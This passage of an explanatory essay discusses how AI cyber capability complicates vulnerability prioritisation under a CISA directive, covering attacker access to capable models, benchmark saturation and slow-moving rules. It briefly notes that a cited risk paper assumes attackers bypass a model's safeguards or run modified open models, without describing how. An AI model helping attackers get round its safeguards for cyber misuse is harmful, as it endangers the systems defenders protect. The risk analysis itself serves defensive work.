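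The directive has some protection against this, because exposure and impact would still separate flaws even if every automation answer were yes. A flaw on an internal machine would still have a later deadline than the same flaw on an exposed one, unless it was in the KEV catalog and gave total control. A rating that combines everything into one label lacks this protection, because once most flaws share the highest label, it barely helps in deciding which to fix first.

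A team therefore needs to know which low-rated flaws have become more dangerous. Expert estimates don't identify these flaws, and retraining identifies them late. Exploitation tests might identify them, but only if the tests were hard enough that many flaws could not be exploited.

### Which models attackers can obtain

The right score also depends on which models attackers can use. While Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to approved organisations, a score for the risk from criminals could reasonably have stayed low, but a score for the risk from a spy agency with its own equally capable model could not.

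Researchers often don't estimate how likely attackers are to gain access to a model's dangerous capabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* assumes that attackers have full use of them, either by bypassing the model's safeguards or by running a modified open model. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues treat access as a separate probability and didn't ask their experts to estimate it.

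The share of criminals with access to a capable model can matter as much as the disagreement between the experts. Suppose criminals succeed 60% of the time with the model and 25% of the time without it. If a tenth of them have it, the average success rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 25% = 28.5%. If nine tenths have it, the rate is 56.5%. The model is equally capable in both cases, so no benchmark could measure the difference.

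AI capability also changes within months. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench and that its successor Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later in 2025, solved about 60%. Linking benchmark scores to risk is meant to make updating risk estimates easy, since researchers can look up a new model's score without asking the experts again. This works only until models can solve the whole benchmark, because further improvement then no longer changes the score.

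Official rules change more slowly than AI models. CISA gave agencies 180 days to prepare for the new deadlines, so the directive will take full effect about eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had followed by August. An analyst's answer about automation could be correct in June but wrong by the time an agency relies on it. CISA's 2022 guide recommends time-stamping evidence of exploitation, but not the automation answer.
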